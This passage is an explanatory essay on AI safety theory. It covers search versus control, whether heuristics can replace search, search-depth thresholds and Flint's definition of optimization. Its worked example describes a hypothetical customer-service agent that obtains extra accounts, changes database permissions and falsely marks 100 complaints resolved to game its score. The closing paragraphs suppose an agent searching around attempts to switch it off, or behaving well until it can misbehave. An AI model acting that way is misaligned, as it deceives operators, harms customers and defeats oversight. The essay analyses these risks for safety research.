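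Demski suspects that search and control differ in type, as a map differs from a territory, and not just in degree. A chess program, for example, can take back a move in its analysis but not on the board. This matters for safety because a system that tries options in a model of the world can discard thousands of failures that nobody sees, whereas a controller makes its mistakes in the world, where people can see them.

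### Situations that training did not cover

People who disagree about the threshold often disagree about whether heuristics can do everything that search does in new situations. If heuristics could, it would matter little which of the two a network used.

In an online discussion of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, one participant described watching a child play logic puzzles. At first the child tried moves more or less at random and backtracked when they failed. With practice she recognized solutions sooner, sometimes at first glance. When the puzzles became harder or were of a new kind, she returned to trial and error. On this view, heuristics come from earlier searches, and a system that meets something new has to search again.

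Another participant proposed a game in which heuristics should be useless. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B to a string, and a computer replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled version that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. Without looking ahead, a player wins half the time. Looking one step ahead raises the chance to 75 percent, two steps to 94 percent and three steps to 99.6 percent. With three steps, the player can choose among eight possible endings, and only one has to win.

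The person defending heuristics replied that the claim covered only realistic tasks, but could not yet define "realistic". Most real problems do have more pattern than a hash. AlphaGo Zero's network played strong Go without tree search, in positions it can't have memorized. The hash game also makes search look more dependable than it is, because the player can calculate every consequence exactly. To search in an unfamiliar situation, an agent needs to know which actions are available, what they would lead to and how good the results would be. MuZero, which relied on a learned model, did worse in unfamiliar mazes when it searched too much.

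### A plan that pays off at the sixth step

Behavior can change abruptly even if search improves gradually and never changes in kind. Suppose a customer-service agent scores one point for every complaint that a database lists as resolved. It can earn a point per step by helping a customer. It could also request a second account, get it approved, open the administrator settings, find the complaints database, change the permissions, and on the sixth step mark all 100 open complaints as resolved. The first five steps earn nothing, so an agent that compares plans only by the points they earn within its search depth would not choose this one until it could search six steps ahead.

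The agent searches to a fixed depth. Its heuristic is uninformative because it counts only the points earned so far, not how close the agent is to the shortcut.

| Search depth | Points from helping customers | Points from the shortcut | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 4 | 0 | Help customers |
| 5 steps | 5 | 0 | Help customers |
| 6 steps | 6 | 100 | Take the shortcut |

An agent that plans five steps ahead never takes the first step towards the shortcut, because it would lose a point by doing so. An agent that plans six steps ahead takes that step immediately. Over six steps, it scores 100 and helps no customers, while the 5-step agent scores 6 and helps six. With ten options at each step, the deeper search covers a million plans instead of 100,000, which is 3.3 more bits, but it uses the same procedure. Developers who tested the 5-step agent from this starting point would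 see no sign of the problem, however often they repeated the test.

The sudden change comes at a depth of six because that is where the reward lies in this problem, not because that depth is special in itself. If 100 tasks had shortcuts of different lengths, with five tasks at each length from 1 to 20, every extra step of depth would add five failures. The overall failure rate would rise in a straight line even though behavior in each task changed abruptly. If all 100 tasks ran on the same software with the same six-step flaw, they would all start failing at a depth of six. A smooth average over many tasks is therefore weak evidence that no single task has a sharp threshold. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly concedes that sharp jumps in behavior can occur even if internal optimization grows gradually.

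### A threshold that moves

The example also supports an intermediate position, that there is no universal threshold but each task may have its own amount of search at which the results become unacceptable. That amount depends on the error in the objective, the available options and the harm people will tolerate. In the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, the peak moved with the quality of the proxy, and the number of bits that Taylor's bound permits depends on the tolerable risk. Small changes to the customer-service task also move its threshold.

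| Change to the task | Shallowest search that takes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | 6 steps |
| The agent already has the second account, approved | 4 steps |
| The shortcut needs two further approvals | 8 steps |
| The heuristic gives a high value to reaching the administrator settings | 3 steps |
| An audit reopens all but 4 of the falsely resolved complaints before the agent is scored | None |

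In the second row, a 5-step agent that passed every earlier test becomes unsafe because someone gave it an account, though the agent itself hasn't changed. In the last row, the objective is accurate enough that the shortcut scores lower than six steps of honest work, so deeper search does no harm. The acceptable depth also depends on how many failures operators can tolerate. If one task in 10,000 contains a six-step shortcut, operators who can accept one failure in 1,000 tasks don't need to limit depth to avoid it, but those who can accept only one in a million need to keep depth below six steps.

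This kind of threshold is easiest to calculate when it is least useful, because operators who know that six steps are too many must already know about the shortcut and could block it instead. Someone who believes in general-purpose search can also object that a stronger search may discover ways to get accounts, tools or information that nobody listed when setting the limit, so developers can't hold the other conditions constant while they increase search. Taylor's bound avoids the first problem, but operators still have to estimate the base risk.

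### Steering without search

Alex Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. This definition of optimization, which *Searching for Search* calls one of the clearest and most popular, doesn't mention search.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone changes the guess to 2 while the program is running, the next move takes it to 1.2 and it returns to 1.41. If someone changes it to 3, the next move overshoots to −1.2 and the program settles on −1.41, the wrong answer. The program recovers from some disturbances but not others,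 and it never compares two candidate answers.

Flint measures the strength of optimization by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier stops it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together optimize more strongly than the ball alone. A tree is also an optimizing system, because it can regrow a lost trunk, although no part of it seems to be considering ways to grow. A bottle cap isn't an optimizing system, because water that has escaped has no tendency to return.

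If danger depends on steering the world reliably, the strength of internal search is at best an indirect guide to it. According to *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, search inside a model of the world seems more powerful than a thermostat's kind of steering, but both push part of the world into a smaller set of states. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they begin explicit search, and that restricting the subject to search leaves out powerful optimizers that work more like a plant. Search can also fail to affect what a system does, as when Leela's final layer rejects a winning move that earlier layers had found.

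An optimizer's measured strength under Flint's definition depends on how someone chooses to describe the possible states, just as bits depend on the default distribution. A commenter noted that anyone can add extra variables to the description of a system and have the system reset them to zero. The range of starting states then becomes enormous while the target stays small, so the system looks like a very strong optimizer.

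Another critic objected that the definition groups AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need entirely different solutions. The critic argued that an agent is different because it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The research group Dovetail likewise considers agents especially dangerous because they are trying to change things, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. The pandemic example partly supports Flint's approach, since a virus can kill millions of people without considering any alternatives. But people can study how a virus spreads and prepare for it, because the virus doesn't plan around what they do.

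Reliability is also hard to judge from past behavior alone. A system that has recovered from every disturbance so far may still fail at the next, unless its internal workings explain why it recovered. A system that recovers by searching may find a way around an obstacle it has never met, including an attempt to switch it off. Demski suggests that a system without internal search could still be severely misaligned, but that it would not plan to behave well only until it had a chance to misbehave. He adds that nobody yet understands these systems well enough to be confident of this.
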